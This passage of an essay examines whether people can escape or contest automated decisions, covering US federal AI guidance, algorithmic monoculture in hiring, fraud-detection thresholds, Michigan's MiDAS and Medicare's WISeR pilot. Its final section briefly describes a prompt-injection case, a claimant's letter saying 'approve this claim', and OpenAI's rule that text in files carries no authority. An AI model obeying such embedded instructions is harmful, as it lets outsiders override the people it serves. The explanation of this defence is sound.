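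As of October 2026, M-25-21 is the rule in force. The Federation of American Scientists described it in 2026 as guidance that superseded M-24-10 with a more flexible model driven by the agencies. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices. OMB has also issued M-26-04, a memorandum on "unbiased AI principles", which required agencies to update their procurement policies by March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Agencies may still offer an opt-out voluntarily, and other laws may require one, but for most federal systems, whether a person can avoid the AI now depends on the agency that runs it.

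### Whether people can use an opt-out without paying for it

Face scans at airports are the best-known example. When the White House announced M-24-10, it promised that travellers would be able to refuse face recognition by the Transportation Security Administration. According to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, travellers who refused would not be delayed or lose their place in line.

The promise covers the right concerns. A traveller with a tight connection may accept a scan she dislikes if refusing means a ten-minute wait, and an opt-out that makes an officer suspicious of her is worse still. But the promise isn't evidence of what happens when travellers refuse. Checking that would require figures on how many travellers know they can refuse, how many do, how much longer those who refuse wait, and whether officers search or question them more often. Few such figures are public, so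 the airport opt-out can't yet serve as proof that such exits work.

Some evidence exists on whether federal agencies offered opt-outs at all. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* reported that 227 of more than 1,700 federal uses of AI affected rights or safety. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reported that nearly half of the uses that affected rights had a process for appealing or opting out by 16 December 2024, about two weeks after the deadline for the safeguards. By then, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of the uses that affected rights or safety.

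More than half of the rights-impacting uses had neither an appeal process nor an opt-out. Agencies evidently made more progress on paperwork than on giving people a way to contest or avoid the AI. Some of these uses may have been exempt or had an extension, so this doesn't prove that agencies broke the rules. The figure also counts appeals and opt-outs together. Many agencies already had appeal procedures they could reuse, so the share of uses with a real opt-out may have been much smaller than the share with either.

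A low opt-out rate would be hard to interpret even with good data. If 2 per cent of travellers refuse a face scan, the other 98 per cent may be content with it, may not have seen the sign, or may be worried about missing a flight. An agency could separate these explanations by clearly telling a random group of travellers that refusing is free and quick, making sure that it is, and comparing their refusal rate with that of other travellers.

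### What it costs to refuse

A sceptic might reply that this is irrelevant because nobody is forced to claim a benefit or keep a job. On this view, Ines can give up her housing benefit if she objects to the fraud score, and the call-centre worker can resign if she dislikes the assistant.

The reply is sometimes right. A consultant with three job offers is free to accept or turn down the employer with the intrusive monitoring software, because she would lose little by refusing. If she accepts, it is fair to count that choice against her later complaints.

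Suppose instead that Ines earns €1,100 a month, pays €750 in rent and receives €400 in housing benefit. After rent, she has €750 left with the benefit and €350 without it. If a neighbour who earns €3,000 a month gives up a €400 tax credit to avoid the same software, she loses the same amount but won't have to choose between food and rent. When Ines keeps claiming, we can infer that she needs the money, but almost nothing about whether she accepts the score.

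A benefit also differs from a job because Ines may be entitled to it. If she is, making her give up the money to refuse the software penalises her by withholding what she is owed. The sceptic's reply doesn't apply to the passer-by, because she never asked the police for anything.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can preserve the appearance of choice while weakening people's ability to choose. Ji takes "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, often irreversible decisions that a person knowingly confronts, not for opt-outs. She contrasted it with converting, in which coercion moves someone into a new way of valuing things, and drifting, in which small steps commit someone before they notice. Ji argues that AI pushes people towards converting or drifting, even though accepting a recommendation, complying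 with a classification or failing to appeal looks like a decision from the outside. Mistakes do the most harm to people with little money, few trusted advisers and little room for error.

One part of this holds up well for people like Ines. Compliance is poor evidence of choice when refusing is expensive, and people with less money are less able to afford to refuse. But the calculation about her rent shows the same thing without any theory of agency.

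The claim that AI itself weakens the ability to choose is less well supported. Ji's paper is conceptual and offers no data on people who refuse benefits or jobs. Its opening case is a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems and invented a publishing contract. Its other main example is a student who picks computer science just as AI is changing the market for programmers. No buyer applied a system to either of them, and the guard could have closed the chat. Ines, by contrast, had no exit even before her welfare office bought software, because there was no other office. The software added a judgement about her that she didn't know existed.

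Ji's claim is also hard to refute as it stands, because the illusion is supposed to arise even where people have plenty of options and feel no pressure. An office could test a narrower version by letting claimants have a person handle their claims instead of the software, as long as they knew about the option and it was just as fast and carried no penalty. If many of them switched, their earlier compliance didn't mean they had accepted the software. If hardly anyone did, most of them probably didn't mind it, and the office would have better evidence of this than the fact that they kept claiming.

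## Whether applying to another employer is a way out

A job applicant may have hundreds of employers to try, but many of them buy their screening software from the same few vendors, so the next employer may reach the same decision as the last. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

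When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants only one crop. They fear it will lead to systemic rejection, in which every organisation a person applies to turns her down. Either can occur without the other. For example, every haulage firm will reject an applicant for a driving job who has no licence, whatever software the firms use.

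### Where the worry came from

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of two firms that each hire one person, using either their own algorithm or a more accurate public one. At some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, the employers lose out. The two people they hire are worse on average than if each firm had used its own algorithm, because two independent judgements contain more information than one judgement used twice.

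In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary algorithmic decisions become a moral problem when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, can shut an applicant out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. They do not think an arbitrary decision is usually a moral problem in itself. In the announcement of a talk, *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel (2025) contrasts this with human mistakes, which typically vary from one person to the next.

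Vendors may also build different products from the same parts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems with shared components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. Its measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If the same people apply to two employers, and each independently rejects half of them, a quarter will be rejected by both. If 40 per cent are rejected by both, the measure is 1.6.

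Researchers used loan, census and law school data to test whether models trained on the same records fail the same people. They trained some groups of models on identical records and others on separate samples from the same population. Error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

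Sharing a large pre-trained model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, models built on the same pre-trained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. An assessor therefore can't predict how similar two employers' verdicts will be just by knowing what their software has in common. She needs the verdicts themselves, which vendors rarely release.

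### Four million applications through one vendor

The vendor pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues records of about 4.2 million job applications, all of which it had screened. From December 2018 to December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The applicants played 12 or 16 short online games intended to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average 58 per cent of applicants.

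Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If someone played badly because she had a migraine, the next employer would therefore assess her on the same results. Some employers also shared a model, as 42 models served positions at more than one company. However, few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so most of the repeated rejections came from different models scoring the same results.

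Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. To judge whether this was more than bad luck, the researchers compared each applicant with randomly chosen people, a different one applying to each of her positions, and calculated how often all of them would be rejected. This baseline keeps each position's rejection rate but removes any tendency to reject the same person. For every number of applications, rejection from every position (systemic rejection) was more common than in the baseline.

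If every position independently rejected half of its applicants, which is more than the average, about 6 per cent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, as would about 0.1 per cent of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people in the data applied to exactly ten, so the 4 per cent rejected by all ten is about 21 people, where chance would predict perhaps one. The departure from chance is well established across the whole dataset, but the figure for ten applications rests on very few cases.

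The cause of the excess is less clear. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and weak candidates would be rejected by every employer even if each used a different and excellent test. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, that the paper has no causal evidence.

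Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline, so Bommasani's team suggests that the excess may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters designed the fictitious CVs to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that employers agree about, and this agreement produces repeated rejections even when employers share no software.

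### What wider applications would have achieved

Because the models always produce the same result from the same gameplay, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models and got usable results for 939 people. Every one of them would have received a recommendation from at least one model, and the least successful would have received 52, or 11 per cent.

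Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that person had actually faced. When people applied to models chosen at random from this set, they needed 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. With 939 people, 0.1 per cent is about one person, so 25 is only a rough figure.

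The average also does not show how unevenly the burden falls. The person whom 11 per cent of models would recommend would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendation if she had applied to ten of the 495 at random, and about a 6 per cent chance if she had applied to 25. Applying elsewhere is a way out for her, but she does not know which employers' models would favour her, and a recommendation only gets her into the pool that a recruiter considers.

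### Audits that average over positions

The same records show why an applicant can't rely on a vendor's published audit to find a fair employer. American regulators look for adverse impact by comparing each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. A statistically significant ratio below 0.80 can prompt an investigation. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold.

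The results change when each position is tested separately. Of the 772 positions where enough applicants had reported their race, 82 (10.6 per cent) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received about 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions had an adverse impact, and these received about 15 per cent of their applications. If both groups had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest rate in the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

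A vendor-wide average can hide adverse impact in particular positions because the vendor's models can favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs. Most of the tested positions had no adverse impact, so a Black applicant might do better by applying to one of those. But she would need to know which they were, and a vendor-wide average doesn't identify them.

About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers think they undercounted the affected positions. Adverse impact can support a legal claim but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

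The whole study has other limits. The researchers count "not recommended" as a rejection, which is reasonable when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average, but they did not see whom employers finally hired. Some clients also sorted the scores into finer bands. The results for games may not hold for software that reads CVs, and the data end in 2022. The most important limit is that every application went through pymetrics, so the study can't show whether the people it rejected did better with employers that used another vendor.

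### Three candidates and two jobs

Raghavan, who helped start the debate, has since argued with Hedden that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When one firm rejects the runner-up, the next may hire her because the top candidate is no longer available.

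Their smallest example has three candidates, here called Ana, Ben and Carla, and two firms that each hire one person. The first firm takes its favourite and the second takes its favourite of the remaining two. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

A shared algorithm can rank the three applicants in six ways. Carla is left out in the two rankings that put her last, so her risk is one third.

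With separate algorithms there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. The first firm hires Ana in two of its six rankings, and the second then prefers Ben to Carla in three of its six, so six pairs leave Carla out. Another six leave her out when the first firm hires Ben and the second prefers Ana. Carla is therefore left out in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one third.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it corrects the common mistake of thinking that using the same software everywhere creates unemployment by itself. Hedden and Raghavan also show that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that every candidate will eventually be hired. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Carla while the other ranks them Carla, Ben, Ana. Ben doesn't get a job, and he still doesn't get one if both firms reverse their rankings the following year. If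 the firms had shared an algorithm, reversing its ranking would have changed who lost out.

A shared algorithm can be more or less likely than separate ones to exclude a whole social group, depending on what we assume about bias. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If none does, sharing is safer, because separate algorithms can still exclude a group through an unlucky combination of rankings.

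### Where the number of places is not fixed

Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if a firm hires everyone above a fixed score. They reply that this amounts to assuming more jobs, which is a fair point about hiring. But pymetrics' cut-off works this way at the screening stage, where the number of people who pass is not fixed. A shared screening algorithm can therefore leave more people without any human consideration, even if the number without jobs stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing the first stage is often of little value to someone who doesn't get the job, though they allow that an interview can bring practice and confidence. Their argument is therefore compatible with the pymetrics findings, which are about recommendations rather than jobs.

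They extend the argument to lending, reasoning that creditors have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This fits a credit squeeze, when banks ration loans. In ordinary times, a bank that finds more borrowers likely to repay at a profit can often raise the money to lend to them. Suppose 1,000 reliable borrowers each apply to two banks, and each bank's program wrongly rejects 10 per cent. If the banks share a program, 100 reliable borrowers get no loan. If the programs err independently, only about 10 get no loan, so about 90 more people can borrow without taking loans away from anyone else.

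Benefits fit the hiring model even less well. An office should pay everybody who qualifies, and Ines's fraud score is over the threshold regardless of how other claimants score. If the agency that pays her childcare subsidy used the same score, one mistake could stop both payments, and no other claimant would gain a place. Her case would resemble hiring only if the office could investigate just, say, 500 cases and chose the claimants with the 500 highest scores.

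Even where the number of places is fixed, a rejected person's chance at the next employer depends on whether it uses the same algorithm. Suppose the first firm has hired Ana and ranked Carla last. If the second firm uses the same algorithm, Carla has no chance there. If it uses a separate one, and every ranking is still equally likely, her chance is one half. Had the first firm ranked her second, she would have been certain to get the next job under a shared algorithm, and her chance under separate ones would still have been one half. Before either firm hires, her risk of getting neither job is one third in both cases. But the exit argument is addressed to people a system has already failed, and applying elsewhere does not help someone at the bottom of a shared ranking.

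Hedden and Raghavan could reply that separate algorithms may be just as rigid, so Carla's result at the second firm is equally settled before she applies. That is true, but if the second ranking is independent of the first, the first firm's mistake about her won't be the reason if she fails again. An assessor who wants to rely on exit as a protection in hiring should therefore find out how many of the people one employer's software rejects pass another's, and compare employers that share a vendor with employers that don't.

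### Lotteries

One proposed remedy is to make the decision partly at random. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a fairness-based reason for someone to receive a good. Broome thinks that when there isn't enough for everyone with a claim, each person should get a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim, because a slightly weaker claim should still count for something.

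Suppose three applicants have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to a single interview. A lottery weighted by those claims gives them chances of 45, 30 and 25 per cent. If four employers each run such a lottery, the weakest applicant's risk of getting no interview falls from 100 per cent to about 32 per cent. The strongest applicant, who would have had all four interviews without the lotteries, now has a 9 per cent risk of getting none. The average claim of the people interviewed drops from 0.9 to 0.71, which is a loss for the employers if the scores are right.

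The other reason for a lottery is that the scores may well be wrong. Models of similar accuracy often disagree about the same person, and Jain and colleagues note that in one standard census dataset, 95 per cent of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners. A fixed rule treats such people as though the software could tell them apart. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel, in an unpublished manuscript, favours having individual firms randomise their screening, because people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject a system that has an inexpensive and less exclusionary alternative.

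Hedden and Raghavan object that Broome offers no argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible, and that fairness may require giving the job to the best candidate. They add that even on Broome's view, adding chance to a system does not always make it fairer. If two people ought to have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the stronger candidate comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

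A modest form of randomisation avoids much of this dispute. In her interview with Smith, Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. A typical pymetrics position turns away about 1,000 people. Letting 5 per cent of them through would add about 50 applications, which would take a little over eight hours to read at ten minutes each. Someone the software rejected ten times would have a 40 per cent chance of reaching a human at least once. The employer might want to do this for its own sake, because it would also learn whether its software was turning away good people.

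Lotteries suit scarce goods. They are not a remedy for Ines, because an office that owes her housing benefit must pay it, and giving her only a random chance of payment would wrong her in a new way.

### A variety of algorithms

The alternative is for employers to use systems that really differ. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) borrows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the more strictly it bars those who fail. The paper argues that severe bottlenecks urgently need relief, and that people need several ways of being assessed as well as several opportunities. Even an accurate test may restrict opportunities too much if everyone has to pass it.

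Variety also gives employers better information. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better candidates than firms that shared one equally good algorithm, and together they learned more about which candidates were good. These gains depend on the algorithms making different mistakes. Systems from vendors that train on similar data may make the same ones, so an employer could pay for a new system and still reject the same people.

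In the same simulations, firms hired slightly better candidates when they pooled the separate estimates into one shared algorithm than when they used separate algorithms. That might be reason enough for an employer to choose pooling instead, if it were affordable, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt. A rejected applicant would get a more accurate verdict, but she would get the same one from every firm that shared the algorithm.

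Applying also takes longer when employers use truly different systems. Applicants could reuse one set of pymetrics games for most of a year, but five different vendors might require five different tests. Hedden and Raghavan note that submitting more applications tends to help when firms use separate algorithms but not when they share one, and that wealthier people can usually submit more. A person who needs a wage by the end of the month may have to stop searching before she applies to the employer whose software would have recommended her.

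## Finding out whose losses the system counts

A welfare office choosing between vendors will probably judge their systems' mistakes by the office's own losses, so people who can't leave a system may not be able to rely on the buyer to switch for them. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still serve one group of people at the expense of another. A short calculation for fraud detection shows how large this conflict can get.

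### The buyer's threshold

Suppose an office has to decide whether to suspend payments on a claim that has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the claim is fraudulent, suspending it gains the office an amount *B*. If the claimant is honest, suspending it costs the office an amount *C*. The office comes out ahead on average when

$$pB>(1-p)C, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

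Suppose *B*, the overpayment the office avoids, is €1,000, and *C*, the staff time needed to handle a complaint, is €50. The threshold is then 50/1,050, or 4.8 per cent, so the office gains by suspending someone who is 95 per cent likely to be honest.

The honest claimant loses much more than €50. Late fees, expensive borrowing and the risk of eviction might cost her €2,000. If the office added her loss to its own, *C* would be €2,050 and the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

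These percentages are probabilities of fraud, whereas Ines's 74 is a score, so the office would first have to check how often claims with a given score are fraudulent. In the invented figures for her office, a cut-off score of 70 flagged 120 fraudsters and 380 honest people, and a cut-off of 85 flagged 75 of each.

| Cut-off score | Office's net gain | Honest claimants' losses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
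| 70 | €101,000 | €760,000 | −€659,000 |
| 85 | €71,250 | €150,000 | −€78,750 |

Suppose two vendors offer equally accurate software, one with the cut-off at 70 and the other at 85. In a trial, the harsher product saves the office almost €30,000 more, so it wins the contract. As with the insurer that preferred the cheaper drug, extra bidders make this outcome more likely. Competition also rewards accuracy, which helps Ines because software that better separates honest from dishonest claimants will flag fewer honest ones, but it gives vendors no reason to count her €2,000.

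With her losses included, even the cut-off of 85 does more harm than good. The office could still investigate fraud but keep paying people while it does so. An honest claimant who was flagged would then lose perhaps €50 worth of time finding documents, *C* would be €100, and the threshold would be 9 per cent. About 13 per cent of the claimants who score between 70 and 85 are committing fraud (45 of 350), so it could be reasonable to investigate Ines, but not to stop her rent money.

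The office's own costs can also fall for worse reasons. If it made complaining so difficult that a wrong flag cost it only €10, its threshold would drop to 1 per cent. And if every wrongly flagged claimant gave up a €400 payment without complaining, *C* would be negative, and the office would save money by suspending everyone.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect suspected fraud and issue the accusations. It operated without human review from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, and judged cases from as far back as 2007. The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

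The penalties made accusations profitable. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency billed people for about five times their original benefits by adding a 400 per cent fine and interest to the repayment. A document published by the Maryland General Assembly adds that the state could take the money directly from people's wages and tax refunds. If a correct flag on a $1,000 overpayment brings in $5,000 and a wrong one costs the agency $50, the threshold at which flagging someone breaks even is about a 1 per cent chance that the flag is correct.

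The best-known statistic about MiDAS, its 93 per cent error rate, comes from a review of cases in which the computer alone had determined that a claimant committed fraud. The agency reviewed 22,427 such cases after Michigan congressman Sander Levin and other federal officials raised concerns, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. In this review, which Undark describes as a partial audit, 93 per cent of the determinations were wrong, or about 20,900 false accusations. The rate doesn't apply to all claimants, most of whom MiDAS presumably never accused, or to cases in which staff took part.

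Other figures cover different groups. The document from the Maryland General Assembly counts 40,195 determinations by the algorithm alone and reports that 85 per cent were wrong, which would be about 34,000. The state auditor's figure of 92 per cent is for appeals, and Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency's finding of fraud survived in only 8 per cent of them. People who appeal may be more likely than others to be innocent, so the appeals figure is a less reliable guide to how many of the others accused by MiDAS were innocent.

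The agency overturned a smaller, though still large, share of the cases that had some staff involvement. It had about 28,000 of these, and by May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and overturned 6,872 (47.5 per cent), according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have caught many of the computer's mistakes, or they may have handled different kinds of case.

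With the invented figures, an office that gains €1,000 from each correct flag and spends €50 on each wrong one would make money even if 93 per cent of its flags were wrong. Out of every 100 flags, the seven correct ones would bring in €7,000 and the 93 wrong ones would cost €4,650. If the office also counted the honest claimants' losses, it would find a net loss of more than €180,000 from the same 100 flags.

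None of this proves that anyone in Michigan made such a calculation. Ordinary mistakes explain much of what went wrong. Lawsuits alleged that the system accepted employers' claims that workers had quit when they had been laid off. In the staff-involved cases, 72 per cent of the reversals concerned quarterly wage information that the agency had averaged, a shortcut much like the one behind Australia's Robodebt scheme. But an agency that profits from false accusations has less reason to look for them. It also hears less about them if the accused can't respond, and Open Minds reports that the auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 so inadequate that people couldn't appeal in time. The state eventually agreed to a $20 million settlement, but the University of Michigan notes that the people affected had waited nearly nine years. A cost that comes so late can have little influence on the officials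 who choose the software.

### Medicare contractors that earn money from denials

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, launched a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot applies to 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. A doctor can either ask a private contractor for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractors use AI, but a clinician must review every denial.

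At least 66 companies applied for the work and CMS chose six, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. A patient has no say in which contractor reviews her request. She could leave traditional Medicare for a private Medicare Advantage plan, but she might well face the same problem there. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers in that market and two others denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025.

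CMS pays its ordinary Medicare contractors for the cost of reviewing claims, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. WISeR's contractors instead get a share of the spending they avert. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for each qualifying denial of a request by taking Medicare's average spending on that treatment in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the contractor's quality. In March, EFF put the contractors' share at up to 20 per cent of the savings, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, gives up to 25 per cent. The article also reports that CMS's own actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

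CMS argues that its rules remove the incentive to deny requests wrongly. A contractor gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for processing every resubmission. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the denial. CMS also audits decisions and can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or end the contract.

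How well the payment rule works depends on how many wrong denials doctors and patients overturn. Suppose a contractor earns $200 from each denial that stands and loses $50 in extra work on each one they overturn. If they overturn four in five wrong denials, the contractor breaks even on them. If they overturn fewer, it profits from wrong denials unless CMS's audits catch it. Quality scores may do little to change this, since EFF found in the released records that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A contractor could make up for a 10 per cent cut by issuing about 11 per cent more denials. The threat of losing the contract is a stronger deterrent, if contractors believe CMS will carry it out.

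CMS also has good reasons to want some of these requests denied. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* cites an inspector general's warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments covered, had risen nearly 700 per cent in two years. CMS administrator Mehmet Oz says the purpose is to give patients the care they need, rather than what an unscrupulous doctor wants to use on them. A correct denial can spare a patient a useless and painful procedure. It then serves both her and the contractor, which is rarely true when a benefit is suspended.

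The data so far can't show how often that happens. According to EFF, two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Virtix's denial rate is far above the one in eight that KFF found among insurers, but CMS picked treatments it suspected of being wasteful, so a high rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. The counts also don't show how many denials doctors or patients later got overturned, which matters most under the payment rule. In June, Democrats in Congress were still pressing CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

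In a research letter in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared treatment in the six states with treatment in the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other treatments by 19.5 per cent over the first six months, relative to the baseline. Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether the savings outweigh the patients' losses.

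Patients can lose out even when their requests are approved, and counts of denials leave out those who spend weeks in pain waiting for an approval. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, although contractors are supposed to respond within three. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

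The payment rule is probably not to blame for all of this. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, and one contractor, Innovaccer, warned that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request for the time being, even though approvals earned it nothing. Hanson also describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors during the first three months, including one that had sent no decision letters. CMS was evidently watching for missed deadlines and missing paperwork as well as for suspicious denials, which are much harder to prove.

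### When the buyer loses too

Buyers sometimes share a subject's losses. A lender that rejects a reliable borrower gives up the profit on her loan. Suppose a bank earns €1,000 if a borrower repays and loses €5,000 if she defaults. In the formula, *B* is €5,000 and *C* is €1,000, so the bank should reject anyone whose risk of default is above 17 per cent. If a rejected borrower can get the same loan elsewhere for €500 more in interest, counting her loss raises the threshold only to 23 per cent, so the bank's own interest protects her fairly well, and much better than the office's interest protects Ines.

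This protection depends on her having another lender. If no other bank will lend to her and she loses a business opportunity worth €5,000, the threshold is 55 per cent when her loss is counted, but the bank's own threshold is still 17 per cent. The pressure on the bank is weaker still because it rarely learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them at random.

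Employers feel a similar pressure when good workers are scarce. A hospital with two qualified applicants for a nursing post will notice if its software rejects both, because the ward will be short of a nurse. The pressure mostly disappears when applicants are plentiful, though employers still feel it over existing staff, who are costly to replace.

Governments answer to voters, which has had some effect in both American cases. Michigan's review followed pressure from Levin, who then called for a second look at every automated determination, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. In June 2026, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to end WISeR's funding, according to Hanson. The bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A stopgap spending law then left the pilot running, with another funding decision due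 by 11 December.

Political pressure is strongest when a system affects many people, they know what caused their trouble, and someone powerful loses along with them. WISeR meets all three conditions fairly well. It could affect up to 6.4 million people, according to an estimate EFF cites, and when a contractor denies a request, the patient's doctor finds out and loses income too. Fraud suspects are in a much weaker position. There are fewer of them, many don't know a program flagged them, and other voters may assume they are guilty. Politicians can win votes by being tough on benefit fraud, and the honest people the software flags will probably be too few to vote them out.

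### When the people who complain most leave first

These pressures rely partly on people who complain, and exit can remove those people. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and that they would also have complained most effectively. In his example of public schools, the parents most troubled by falling standards move their children to private schools, and the remaining families lose their best advocates. Those who stay can therefore be worse off when a few people leave than when nobody does.

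The threshold formula shows how this could hurt people like Ines. Suppose an office wrongly flags 100 people and 25 of them complain, each complaint costing the office €200. That averages €50 per wrong flag, the figure used earlier. Now suppose 15 of those who complain leave, perhaps by moving to another city. Only ten of the remaining 85 people complain, so the average cost falls to about €24. The office's threshold then drops from 4.8 to 2.3 per cent, which makes the software harsher on everyone who stayed, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

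CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes a planned "gold card", which would exempt doctors and hospitals from review if contractors approve enough of their requests. It makes sense to stop checking those who are nearly always right, and their patients would get treatment sooner. But those exempted are likely to include large hospitals with staff to handle the paperwork, which are also best able to lobby Congress. Small practices and their patients could be left to complain without them. CMS could guard against this by publishing separate denial rates and waiting times for those still under review.

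### How model developers rank the people involved

If the buyer's software runs on a language model, the model's developer also has some say in whose interests count. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules about this.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of "principal" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the order isn't strict. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, which in effect protects their ability to exit.

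If the welfare office uses Claude to summarise Ines's file, the office is the operator, the caseworker is the user, and Ines is not a principal. Anthropic still wants Claude to care about the wellbeing of people in her position. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. When Claude weighs possible harms, Anthropic also wants it to consider whether the people who would bear them have consented, and Ines has not.

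The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Text inside a file has no authority by default, so the model can use a letter from Ines as information without having to follow any instructions in it. This is sensible, because otherwise a fraudster could get paid by writing "approve this claim" in his letter. OpenAI's limits on harmful behaviour, which developers can't remove, protect people outside the conversation.

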